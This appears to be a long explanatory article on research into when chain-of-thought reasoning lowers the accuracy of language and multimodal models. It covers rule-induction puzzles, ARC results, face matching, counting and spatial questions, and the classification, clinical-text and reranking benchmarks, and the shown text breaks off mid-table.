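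On both datasets, models were worse at finding rules than at applying them. Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought usually helps models carry out steps, but applying a list function may only require finding a 0 and copying what follows it. Chain of thought therefore helps little at that stage, and most of the difficulty is in guessing the rule.

Ambiguous examples may account for some of the wrong rules. If a prompt shows only that 1, 2, 3 becomes 3 and that 4, 5, 9 becomes 9, the rule could be to keep the last number or the largest. A function that implements the wrong one would fail the test despite fitting every example in the prompt. But direct answering uses the same examples, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain why it did better.

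### Right answers after wrong rules

On List Function, the share of items on which models passed both stages was close to their accuracy with chain of thought, as expected if they reached their answers by finding a rule and applying it. On MiniSCAN, they passed both stages on only 5.32% of items but answered 16.65% correctly, so at least two thirds of the correct answers came on items where the model had failed to find the rule, failed to apply it, or both.

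Llama 3.1 405B's stated rule for the list problem above was to keep each number that comes after a larger one, skipping zeros. The first demonstration contradicts this, because 18 comes after 81 and isn't in the output. The Python function the model wrote would have returned 89, 21, 53, 40 for the new list, but the model gave the correct answer, 53, 40, 93.

In a published MiniSCAN example, Qwen 2.5 72B had to work out what several invented words meant. It took "thrioks" to mean "flauw", but "thrioks" actually swaps the phrases on either side of it. The model's answer was still correct and didn't contain "flauw". This case is less impressive than the first because the phrase to be translated used only one ordinary word, repeated. Swapping its parts made no visible difference, so the model could answer correctly without understanding the swap.

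Zheng and colleagues conclude that two processes contribute to an answer with chain of thought. The explicit process is the reasoning the model writes down. The implicit process resembles direct answering and can produce the right output even when the written rule is wrong. In their account, chain of thought lowers accuracy because the explicit process is unreliable and the extra text makes the implicit process less effective.

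The two contributions can be compared on the questions that models answered correctly with chain of thought. Among these, cases where the stated rule was wrong but direct answering succeeded were 7.5 times as common on List Function, and 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN, as cases where the rule was right but direct answering failed.

These ratios don't show that the implicit process produced the answers. Suppose that, among the correct chain-of-thought answers, the model also succeeds directly on 80% and states the right rule on 50%, and that the two are independent. Direct success with a wrong rule would then make up 40% of cases and direct failure with the right rule 10%, a ratio of four. A large ratio can arise just because models answer directly more reliably than they state rules.

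The individual cases are better evidence. A model that writes down one rule and gives an answer that contradicts it can't have got the answer by following that rule. It is less certain how often this happens, because the researchers tested rule-finding with a separate prompt, and a model might have stated the wrong rule in response to that prompt but used the right one in its ordinary chain of thought.

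Chain of thought lowered accuracy on MiniSCAN by 3.7 points, and would have lowered it far more if models had always followed the rules they stated.

### The first reasoning models only caught up

Zheng and colleagues also tested three reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025 on three of the datasets. They compared them with ordinary models that answered directly. The table adds DeepSeek-V3's scores with chain of thought, from the main experiment:

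| Model | Method | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct answering | 27.5% | 30.8% | 21.1% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prompted chain of thought | 15.4% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Built-in reasoning | 28.9% | 24.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Direct answering | 24.8% | 36.0% | 24.3% | 28.4% |
| o1-mini | Built-in reasoning | 30.2% | 10.6% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
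| QwQ-32B | Built-in reasoning | 18.7% | 13.0% | 8.8% | 13.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 did no better on average than DeepSeek-V3 answering directly. The reasoning models as a group used about 40 times as many tokens, so direct answering was clearly the better value for someone choosing between these models in early 2025.

The table also shows how much training can change the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and trained it to reason. Prompting V3 to reason cut its average by more than half, and R1 scored about twice as high as V3 did with prompted chain of thought. The two models have different weights, so the comparison isn't a clean measure of reasoning, but it suggests that much of V3's loss came from reasoning badly.

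R1's average also combines gains and losses. Compared with V3's direct answers, R1 scored 6.5 points higher on RAVEN and 6.8 points lower on COGS. One possible reason for the loss is COGS's detailed output format, which a model can copy from the examples but may get wrong when it tries to state the rules.

o1-mini scored highest on MiniARC, but it solved only four more of the 149 puzzles than V3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

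### Newer models on ARC

The strongest evidence on later models comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests based on the ARC puzzles. It calls the original set ARC-AGI-1 and keeps some of the puzzles semi-private. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those in *The Curse of CoT*, which used different puzzles.

The early results were broadly consistent with those of Zheng and colleagues. In 2024, ARC Prize found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.2% of the public puzzles, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 21% in less than a tenth of the time. On the semi-private puzzles, o1-preview did slightly better, solving 18% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14%.

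Reasoning models soon scored well above non-reasoning models. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports scores of 5% for GPT-4o and 15.8% for R1. The full o1 scored 20.5% at low reasoning effort, 31% at medium and 35% at high. By mid-2025, according to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, OpenAI's o3 had reached 60.8% at high effort, while Grok 3, a non-reasoning model, scored 5.5%.

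In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% at low effort and 92.5% at maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor scored 97.5% in July at both high and maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

None of these ARC-AGI-1 results includes a run of the same model with thinking off. But the best models now score too high on this task for reasoning to be lowering their accuracy by much. Opus 5 is 2.5 points short of 100%, so reasoning can't be lowering its score by more than that.

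The finding of Zheng and colleagues therefore seems to be about models that were bad at inferring rules. A model that reasons at length can solve nearly all ARC puzzles, which it couldn't do if writing out a rule were inherently a poor way to solve them.

Familiarity with the puzzles may explain part of the improvement. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that the scores of leading reasoning models depend on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge, and that test material can leak into training in new ways. The puzzles are easier for a model that has learned many similar rules in training. Still, scores also rose on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025. The best result in the mid-2025 comparison was 8.6%, and Opus 5 reached 90.4% a year later.

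### One model with reasoning off and on

ARC Prize has published a comparison that includes a setting without reasoning for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026. The test was ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games with no instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, meaning the software that runs the game and decides what the model can see:

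| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

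With the Standard harness, a little reasoning scored 17.7 points lower than none, while maximum reasoning scored 27.5 points higher than none. A model with reasoning set to "none" can still work things out in its notes rather than answer directly, so the drop shouldn't be read as another case of the "curse". The run without reasoning also cost almost twice as much as the run at maximum effort ($49,791 against $26,098), which suggests that the model was doing a lot of work elsewhere.

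The drop at low effort disappears with the Provider Adapter. This may be because the model, at low effort, worked out some of the rules in its hidden reasoning but didn't copy them into its notes, so the Standard harness discarded them before the next move. The published scores don't show whether this happened.

OpenAI reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting off the beginning. OpenAI was testing its own model and changed two things at once, but the result suggests that reasoning text between the evidence and the answer can help a model that reasons well, because the text records what the model has already worked out. On the list and grid puzzles of 2025, such text more often contained a wrong rule.

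Newer models still infer wrong rules when the task is unfamiliar enough. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and the models' reasoning. Both models scored below 1%, and they sometimes adopted a false rule or abandoned a correct one. None of the runs had reasoning turned off, so they don't show whether the models would have done better by answering directly.

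ARC results also can't show how reasoning affects accuracy on the language tasks. COGS would be the most useful dataset to rerun, on a current model with thinking off and on, because R1 did clearly worse on it than V3 did without reasoning.

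## Faces, counting and other visual tasks

Researchers have found that chain-of-thought reasoning can make multimodal models (those that take images as well as text) less accurate at matching faces, counting objects, marking where something is in a picture and judging spatial relations. When a model writes a chain of thought about an image, it puts part of the image into words, and those words may leave out a detail needed to answer correctly.

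The experiments only weakly support the explanation that reasoning lowers accuracy because verbal descriptions leave out visual detail. Many of the answers are easy to put into words, and in one face test accuracy fell more when verbal descriptions could tell the candidates apart. More often, models seem to describe the wrong part of the image, or what would usually be there instead of what is. The clearest losses come from models released in 2024 and 2025. On spatial questions, GPT-5 scored about the same with or without a prompt to reason.

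### Two faces with one description

Suppose two young white women both have green eyes and long, curly red hair, but one has a slightly longer nose. A person can see the difference in their photographs, but can't tell the women apart from a description that mentions only the features they share.

A method that uses only the description of an image gives the same answer for any two images with the same description, even if the correct answers differ. Given five faces that share a description, it would find the right one 20% of the time.

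Putting a face into words doesn't have to lower a model's accuracy, because the image stays in its input. The chance of a correct answer a is p(a | i, x, r), which depends on the image i and the question x as well as the reasoning r. Witnesses in the 1990 robbery experiment, by contrast, had only their memory of the robber. A description lowers a model's accuracy only if the model relies on it when relying on the image would have worked better.

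### Picking one face out of five

In the face test by Liu and colleagues, a model saw a picture of one person and had to pick the same person from five candidates. All the pictures in a problem fitted one description, which covered race, gender, age group, eye colour, and the length, colour and type of hair. The test had 500 problems with 2,500 different faces. The chain-of-thought prompt was the direct prompt plus "Let's think step by step". These are the results for six models, all from 2024:

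| Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought | CoT effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% | −3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% | −11.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% | −12.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% | −14.4 |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% | −2.0 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% | −3.2 |

Every model scored lower with chain of thought, though the drop for the larger InternVL2 model could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Both InternVL2 models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Weak models often replied that all the pictures showed the same person, so their scores are poor evidence about reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by only 3 points, but its errors rose from 11 to 26.

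Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 94.8% accuracy also shows that a model can keep using the image while it reasons. Suppose that a model, when reasoning, answers from the shared description alone on a fraction w of the problems, with 20% accuracy, and does as well as usual on the rest. If its accuracy without reasoning is d, its accuracy with reasoning is (1 − w)·d + 0.2·w. The drops in accuracy would then imply that GPT-4o relied only on the description in about 29% of the problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 4%.

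A further test makes this account doubtful. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 problems in which the five candidates had different descriptions, so that "short grey hair" might be enough to find the right person. A model that relied on words should have lost less accuracy here than on the main test. Instead, GPT-4o's accuracy fell 29 points, from 61% to 32%, which is about two standard errors more than on the main test. Chance may explain part of that difference, but there is no sign of the smaller loss that the account predicts.

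The paper prints one failed chain, which starts with a plan to compare hairstyle and clothing. GPT-4o then picks the wrong face on the grounds that it has "the same ear shape and hairstyle" as the first. Hairstyle was nearly useless in this test, since all the candidates had hair of the same length, colour and type. GPT-4o used a feature that is easy to name, much as it did on the vehicle task.

To check whether reasoning merely confused the model about the order of the pictures, the researchers also showed GPT-4o two faces at a time and asked whether they belonged to the same person. Accuracy fell from 72% to 62% with reasoning. With only 100 problems, the drop is about 1.5 standard errors if the runs are independent, so confusion about order remains a possible cause of part of the main result.

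All the faces were synthetic. The image generator drew both pictures of the right person side by side in one image, and it made the four wrong candidates by editing one of those two. The matching pair might therefore share traces of lighting or texture that a model can detect without comparing faces. If so, some of the accuracy that models lost by reasoning had little to do with recognising people. Testing with real photographs of the same person taken on different days would remove this doubt.

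### Counting and locating objects

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, tested a much wider range of visual tasks. They compared direct answering with chain of thought on 12 kinds of task, using 14 models without built-in reasoning, among them GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. They also tested eight reasoning models. These are the average effects of chain of thought that they report for the first group:

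| Task | What the model has to do | Mean CoT effect |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Count the items in a picture | −4.8 |
| Visual grounding | Give the coordinates of a box around a described object | −4.6 |
| Knowledge questions | Combine a picture with general knowledge | −3.3 |
| Science | Answer university-level questions with figures | +2.9 |
| Multi-image tasks | Compare or combine several pictures | +4.9 |
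| Mathematics | Solve problems with diagrams | +6.1 |

On multi-image tasks, models tended to describe each picture in turn and then compare the descriptions, which raised their accuracy. This is a counterexample to the idea that words are a poor medium for images. On logic puzzles, and on algorithmic puzzles such as finding how many minutes rot takes to spread through a grid of fruit, reasoning often made larger models more accurate but tended to make smaller ones less accurate.

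The tests were small, with 200 questions for most tasks and 300 for grounding, so each model's result is noisy. Averaging over 14 models reduces this noise less than it would if they had answered different questions.

A lack of words can't explain the loss of accuracy on counting tasks, because a model can list the objects it sees. In the published example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed a purple bicycle, a yellow car, a blue scooter and four other vehicles, and answered seven. The right answer was nine. Listing was a reasonable method, but the model left out two objects and then counted the list instead of the picture.

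The grounding result is harder to interpret. In the example, InternVL3-38B gave the top-left and bottom-right corners of the box after reasoning, but an unlabelled list of four numbers when it answered directly. The reference answer used a third format, a corner with a width and height. Scoring software that misread one of the model's formats would distort the comparison. The prompts were also confusing, since they asked for the letter of an answer option as well as coordinates. The counting result is better evidence of a real loss because the task requires only a number.

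### Spatial questions

Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, tested 17 models and several others from OpenAI on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. The questions cover matters such as which object is nearer, which way something faces and how a scene looks from another viewpoint. These are some of the average scores over the 13 sets:

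| Model | Direct prompt | Chain of thought | CoT effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.39% | 61.91% | −4.48 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 65.35% | 62.26% | −3.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.68% | 59.68% | −3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.11% | 64.50% | −2.61 |
| GPT-4o | 65.05% | 65.55% | +0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66.07% | 65.43% | −0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 69.65% | 69.00% | −0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.78% | 69.86% | +0.08 |
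| GPT-5-nano | 61.86% | 60.63% | −1.23 |

The paper reports an average loss of about 3 points. For the seven open general-purpose models in its detailed results, the average is 2.5. The changes for the last four models in the table are small enough to be noise. Some of the sets have fewer than 200 questions, so the standard error of a difference between two of these averages is roughly 0.8 points if the runs are independent.

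Some of the largest individual losses look like failures to give an answer. On a test that requires several images, InternVL3.5-38B fell from 30.6% to 12.7% with chain of thought. Most models given a blank image instead of the real ones scored between 21% and 29% on the same test, so 12.7% is too low to come from ordinary wrong answers. The scoring model gave no credit when it found no clear final choice, which may explain the low score. This test accounts for 1.4 points of InternVL3.5-38B's average loss.

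The direct prompt left out the instruction to think but didn't tell models to answer immediately, so GPT-5 may have reasoned in both conditions. The tiny difference between them therefore doesn't show that reasoning has become harmless. Switching a model's thinking mode on and off is a cleaner test. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, turning it on lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score but raised Qwen3.5-27B's, which suggests that the larger model reasons about space well enough to benefit.

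Chain of thought changed Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's average score only slightly, but it had larger effects on some individual tests. The model scored 7.6 points lower with chain of thought on BLINK, a broad test of visual perception, and 5.0 points higher on SpatialBench, which covers topics such as position and size. The SpatialBench result is less certain because the test has only 174 questions.

### Training with and without thinking

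The models that Kancheti and colleagues tested include eight reasoning models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Six of the eight scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did with chain of thought, but seven scored lower than it did when it answered directly. The training mostly made the models better at reasoning about space, but usually not enough to match the original model's direct answers.

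Six of the eight also scored 0.1 to 1.8 points higher when the prompt didn't ask them to reason. GThinker scored 23 points higher when asked to reason, but only because its output broke down under the direct prompt, where it sometimes printed blank lines until it reached the length limit.

Training mainly on mathematics may be part of the problem. Jin and colleagues compared reasoning models with the models they came from and found that the open reasoning models improved little on average across the 12 kinds of task. They suggest that developers trained these models mostly on mathematical problems because the answers are easy to check automatically. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Google's reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved much more broadly and gained 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles.

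The emphasis on mathematics can't be the whole explanation. ViGoRL and TreeVGR, two of the eight models built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, received training specifically for spatial tasks, yet they scored 2.0 and 1.6 points below the base model's direct answers. Prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself to reason, with no further training, lowered its score by 3 points.

A more direct test is to train the same model twice, once to think before answering and once to answer immediately. In *To Think or Not To Think*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) first extended reinforcement learning with explicit thinking to image classification, where it did much better than ordinary training on correct answers, and then questioned whether the thinking was necessary. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning without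 thinking can work better for classification, especially in small models, and adopts that method. The prompt forbids any reasoning, and the model earns a reward only when its answer exactly matches the correct one. Some of the benefit of reinforcement learning on these tasks therefore doesn't depend on written reasoning.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks*, instead rewarded models for thinking more. This helped on complicated visual tasks and hurt on simple ones, as expected from the break-even calculation.

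Even a model that gains nothing from thinking on average may need it for some questions. *Think or Not?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with and without thinking on AITZ, a test of operating phone apps from screenshots. The model was right both ways on 52.1% of the items, and right only without thinking on another 14.5%. The net effect on accuracy also depends on how many items it got right only with thinking. Prompting the model to skip thinking on easy items didn't work, because it kept writing full reasoning, so the researchers had to train it to choose when to think.

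### Where the model looks

A transformer uses attention weights to set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Software divides images into tokens too, so researchers can measure how much weight falls on each part of a picture. If reasoning shifts weight away from the image, a model could lose accuracy even when the reasoning text is correct.

Jin and colleagues found that as reasoning models wrote longer chains, more of their attention went to the text they had already written and less to the image. They also cut each chain into ten equal parts and used GPT-4.1 to label the passages in which a model reconsidered something. Passages that reconsidered the model's own arguments were most common in the middle of the chain, while passages that reconsidered the image became less and less common as the chain went on.

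However, these measurements come from mathematical and logical problems, and chain of thought helped most in mathematics. A model that has read the angles off a diagram may no longer need the diagram, so declining attention to the image is not enough to lower accuracy. The decline should matter more for faces, because the model can't write down everything it needs. But GPT-4o's failed chain on the faces was only about 40 words long, which leaves little room for attention to decline.

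Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, measured attention before the model had written anything. They used 1,450 questions from TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, such as the name on a shop sign. For each question they knew which part of the picture held the answer, and they calculated

focus = (average attention to an image token in that part) / (average attention to an image token anywhere in the picture).

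Suppose 5 of a picture's 100 tokens cover the sign. If those 5 receive 20% of the attention, the focus is 0.04/0.01 = 4. If they receive 10%, the focus is 2.

Both focus and accuracy were lower when the prompt asked for reasoning than when it asked for a direct answer. Focus was measured at the last token of the question, before the model had produced any reasoning, so the length of the reasoning can't explain the difference. The request to reason had already spread attention over more of the picture. A prompt that steered the model towards the relevant region raised both focus and accuracy above their direct-answer levels.

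Most of the failed chains in this experiment contained largely correct descriptions, but these were often irrelevant to the question. This is strong evidence against the idea that the models lost detail because words couldn't express it. The answer to a TextVQA question is text, so a model that describes the right part of the picture can copy the answer.

It is less certain that scattered attention causes the wrong answers, since easy questions might produce both focused attention and correct answers. Peng and colleagues therefore increased the attention to image regions that seemed relevant while the model reasoned. Accuracy rose in 10 of 12 comparisons across four Qwen models and three tests, but usually by only about one percentage point. The largest gain was from 66.7% to 74.0%, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HaloQuest, a test of whether models invent visual details. The comparisons don't include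 direct answering, so they don't show how much of the accuracy lost to reasoning this recovers. If scattered attention were the main cause, the gains would probably be larger and more consistent.

### Describing a picture that isn't there

Reasoning can also lead a model to answer from what similar images usually show instead of what is in the image. Kancheti and colleagues tested this by replacing every picture with a plain grey one and adding the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76% of the time with the direct prompt but 43% with chain of thought. The eight reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option between 6% and 48% of the time.

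One question was about the position of a cave relative to some trees. ViGoRL placed the cave entrance at the bottom of the image and the trees higher up, gave coordinates for points in the grey rectangle, and answered "below". That is a sensible guess about caves and would often be right for a real photograph, so this kind of error is hard to notice in ordinary tests.

The same guessing can raise scores. On the grey pictures without the extra option, Vision-G1 scored 44.5%, compared with 38.8% expected by chance. It was also the only one of the eight reasoning models to beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B's direct answers on the real pictures. Its lead was 0.6 points, so part of it may come from clues in the questions.

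Of these experiments, this one shows most clearly that asking a model to reason can make it rely less on the image. The two Qwen2.5-VL-7B results differ by 33 points, even though they come from the same weights. But a blank picture is an extreme case, because it contains nothing to contradict the model's guesses. It is still unknown how often the model's expectations override a picture that does show the answer.

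In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Jin and colleagues covered the crucial part of a picture with a mosaic. Reasoning models then expressed more doubt about what they could see but still seldom declined to answer.

### Cropping and drawing while reasoning

If models stop using the image as they reason, bringing it back into the reasoning might help. Some models can now crop or enlarge a picture partway through a chain of thought. In one case that Jin and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 enlarged a region hidden by a mosaic, concluded that it lacked the information and declined to answer. In another, it used a separate tool to locate the pieces on a chessboard, then ran code to solve the puzzle. These are individual successes, and they don't include a comparison of o3 with the tools, o3 without them and direct answering.

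Other methods also keep the image available during reasoning. The survey *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025) describes one that carries image information into the later stages of reasoning. *COOPER* (2025) trains a model to produce intermediate images, such as depth maps or object outlines, when it predicts that they would help.

The few figures available are discouraging. Peng and colleagues tried an existing method called ICoT, which inserts pieces of the picture between reasoning steps. It lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B on all three of their tests, by 6 to 10 points. They ran it as a rival to their own method and may not have set it up as well as its inventors would have, but the result shows that inserting parts of the image isn't enough by itself, and that the model also has to pick the right parts.

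Reasoning that points to places in the image has had mixed results. ViGoRL ties each step of its reasoning to a pair of coordinates. It scored 86.1% on a test of depth and position in three dimensions, compared with 83.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering directly. Over all 13 spatial tests, though, ViGoRL did 1.8 points worse with reasoning than without it.

Models may also need training to use visual tools. When Jin and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to reason with a choice of tools, it tended to pick tools for text and numbers, such as a calculator, over visual tools that would have helped.

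## Classifying, ranking and judging text

A reader judges whether a film review is positive by weighing many small signals at once, such as word choice, tone and the balance of praise and complaints. Researchers have tested whether models make such judgments less accurately when they reason in writing first, on tasks involving sentiment, toxicity, hospital notes, search results and common sense.

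On ordinary labeling tasks, chain-of-thought reasoning usually changes accuracy by a few points, in either direction. The losses are clearest when a task needs a graded score, as in ranking search results or catching harmful messages with very few false alarms. After reasoning to a verdict, a model tends to give it almost full confidence, and scores that are nearly all 0 or 1 are of little use for ranking texts.

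### Labels that need steps

These tasks ask for one label, score or order for a text, and no step computes a new quantity. A crude model gives each signal in the text a value xᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and compares the total with a threshold t:

label = positive if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t.

Reasoning could change the answer by changing the weights or by moving the threshold.

Some classifications do need steps. Suppose a law defines burglary as entering a building without permission and with intent to steal. A model has to settle three questions and combine them:

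burglary = entry ∧ no permission ∧ intent.

In a burglary case, strong evidence of intent can't make up for the defendant having had permission to enter. Writing down the three findings should help with this decision. In a film review, a wonderful ending can make up for a dull first half, and there is less to write down.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models from 2024 on four yes/no tasks, with 500 test questions each. These are the CoT effects:

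| Model | Logical deduction | Sports | Social behaviour | Anachronisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.2 | +9.2 | +2.6 | +4.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +24.2 | +11.2 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | +3.4 | +7.8 | −0.4 | −10.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +10.8 | +11.2 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +10.2 | +7.4 | −0.6 | +11.8 |

In the sports task, a model judges whether a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. It can reason through this in steps, recalling which sport the player plays and which sport the phrase belongs to, then comparing them. Judging whether someone's behaviour is socially acceptable is more like weighing signals, and reasoning made almost no difference there.

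In the anachronism task, a model decides whether a statement about a historical event contains something from the wrong period. Chain of thought lowered Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy from 77.6% to 67.2% but raised the 7B model's from 75.2% to 87.0%. Both changes are more than three standard errors, even treating the runs as independent. The two models did about equally well answering directly, so the difference probably comes from the quality of their reasoning. The question takes only two steps to settle if the model recalls the right dates, but a very small model may get them wrong.

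### Hospital notes

The largest study of this kind, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using health records, case reports and online consultations. Of the 95 models, 82 scored lower when prompted to reason step by step than when prompted for the answer alone. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. Step-by-step prompting still lowered scores when the researchers reworded the prompts four ways for four of the models.

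These scores average results from classification and other tasks, including event extraction, question answering and summarization. For the last two, the score measures how many words the output shares with a reference text.

The full results also compare six Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using the same weights. Under the prompt for the answer alone, however, all six scored higher with thinking on, by about 2 to 6 points. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 40.0 with thinking and 33.9 without. With thinking on, adding the instruction to reason step by step lowered the scores of all six models.

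So built-in reasoning helped these models with clinical text, but accuracy fell when prompts asked for reasoning in the visible reply. One reason may be that a long reply makes the final answer harder to extract. Wu and colleagues restricted one analysis to models that gave a valid answer more than 90% of the time with chain of thought, which implies that some models fell short of that rate.

Some of the written reasoning was also wrong. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 check chains from four models on three difficult tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would die. o3 found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains and 25.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's. A clinician who reviewed a sample noticed that some chains treated an old condition as current. Chains that ended in a wrong answer also contained more numbers and more lab-test abbreviations.

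Longer chains were associated with larger losses in accuracy, even though the researchers compared each chain with a direct answer to the same note. The loss was smaller when the chain mentioned more of the medical concepts in the note. A confusing note could produce both a rambling chain and a wrong answer, so neither finding proves a cause, but both fit the idea that models lose accuracy when their reasoning drifts from the text.

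### News, questions and sarcasm

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared direct answering with chain of thought on five standard classification datasets, running each combination five times. These are the CoT effects for the four small models, which date from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | News topic | Question type | Sentiment | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +3.8 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
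| Gemma 3 4B | +3.2 | −2.8 | 0.0 | +14.5 | +21.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.9 | −5.8 | −0.3 | −10.1 | −21.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 | +17.4 | +26.5 |

The large changes in accuracy on sarcasm mostly reflect how the models did without reasoning. Their direct answers scored from 29% to 78%, while with chain of thought all four models scored between 50% and 59%, which was a large gain for Gemma and a large loss for Llama. A score of 29% on a yes/no question is far below chance, so a model that gets it must be using one of the labels much too often.

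Chain-of-thought reasoning lowered all four models' accuracy at identifying what type of answer a question calls for, such as a person, a place or a number. Much of this loss seems to be random error that varies from one attempt to the next. Taking a majority vote over several chains raised Llama 3.1 8B from 76.4% to 85.1%, above the 82.2% it scored when answering directly. With voting, Gemma and Qwen also did better than with direct answers. The experiment sampled text with a lot of randomness, which has more chances to cause an error in a chain of reasoning than in a one-word answer.

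More elaborate reasoning could lower scores much more. With tree-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o mini fell from 83.1% to 49.2% on news topics, although the same method raised its score on irony and sarcasm.

The five larger models, including GPT-5.2 (December 2025), did better. Guo and colleagues report that ordinary chain of thought typically raised these models' scores by 1 to 3%.

### Sentiment

*Task Complexity Matters* reports that reasoning lowered scores on IMDB film reviews by up to 19.9 points. That figure compares DeepSeek R1 with V3, which were trained separately, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. When the prompt includes solved examples, both models score 99.3%.

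The study also switched thinking on and off in seven models from 2025, from the Qwen3, Granite and Magistral families. These are the average changes in F1:

| Dataset | Number of labels | No examples in the prompt | Best number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Amazon product reviews | 5 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| GoEmotions | 27 | +4.3 | +3.4 |

Thinking made almost no difference on film reviews. The 3-point loss on Amazon reviews comes mainly from two models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3-32B, and the other five lost less than a point on average. Without examples in the prompt, the effect on Amazon reviews ranged from a 10.2-point loss for Granite 3.3 2B to a 12.2-point gain for Magistral.

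The researchers suggest that reasoning helps with 27 labels because telling disappointment from sadness takes some thought. Another explanation follows from the break-even calculation. Direct answers scored about 97 on film reviews and only 32 on GoEmotions, so reasoning could raise the film review score very little but could lower it considerably.

Other work on sentiment finds that chain of thought has little effect or hurts performance. *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis* (Zheng, Zhao and Li, 2025) reports that it had minimal impact and that the models relied mostly on the solved examples. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025), which used financial text, found that direct answers agreed best with human labels and that agreement fell steadily as outputs grew longer. It also found that giving the label first and explaining it afterwards worked better than reasoning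 first.

### Ranking search results

A search engine often works in two stages. A fast method fetches perhaps a hundred passages, and then a slower model, called a reranker, scores each one and sorts them. The scores have to show which relevant passages are more relevant than others.

Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, ran an unusually well-controlled test of whether reasoning helps with this. They trained two rerankers from each of three Qwen 2.5 base models, using the same 386,000 or so examples. One learned to write a chain of thought and then "true" or "false", and the other learned to write only "true" or "false". Both take their score from the probabilities of those two words:

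score = p(true) / (p(true) + p(false)).

The researchers also ran the reasoning reranker with its reasoning switched off, by inserting a sentence to the effect that it had finished thinking. These are the results for the 7B models, on a measure that rewards placing the most relevant passages near the top:

| Reranker | MS MARCO (ordinary web searches) | BRIGHT (searches that need reasoning) |
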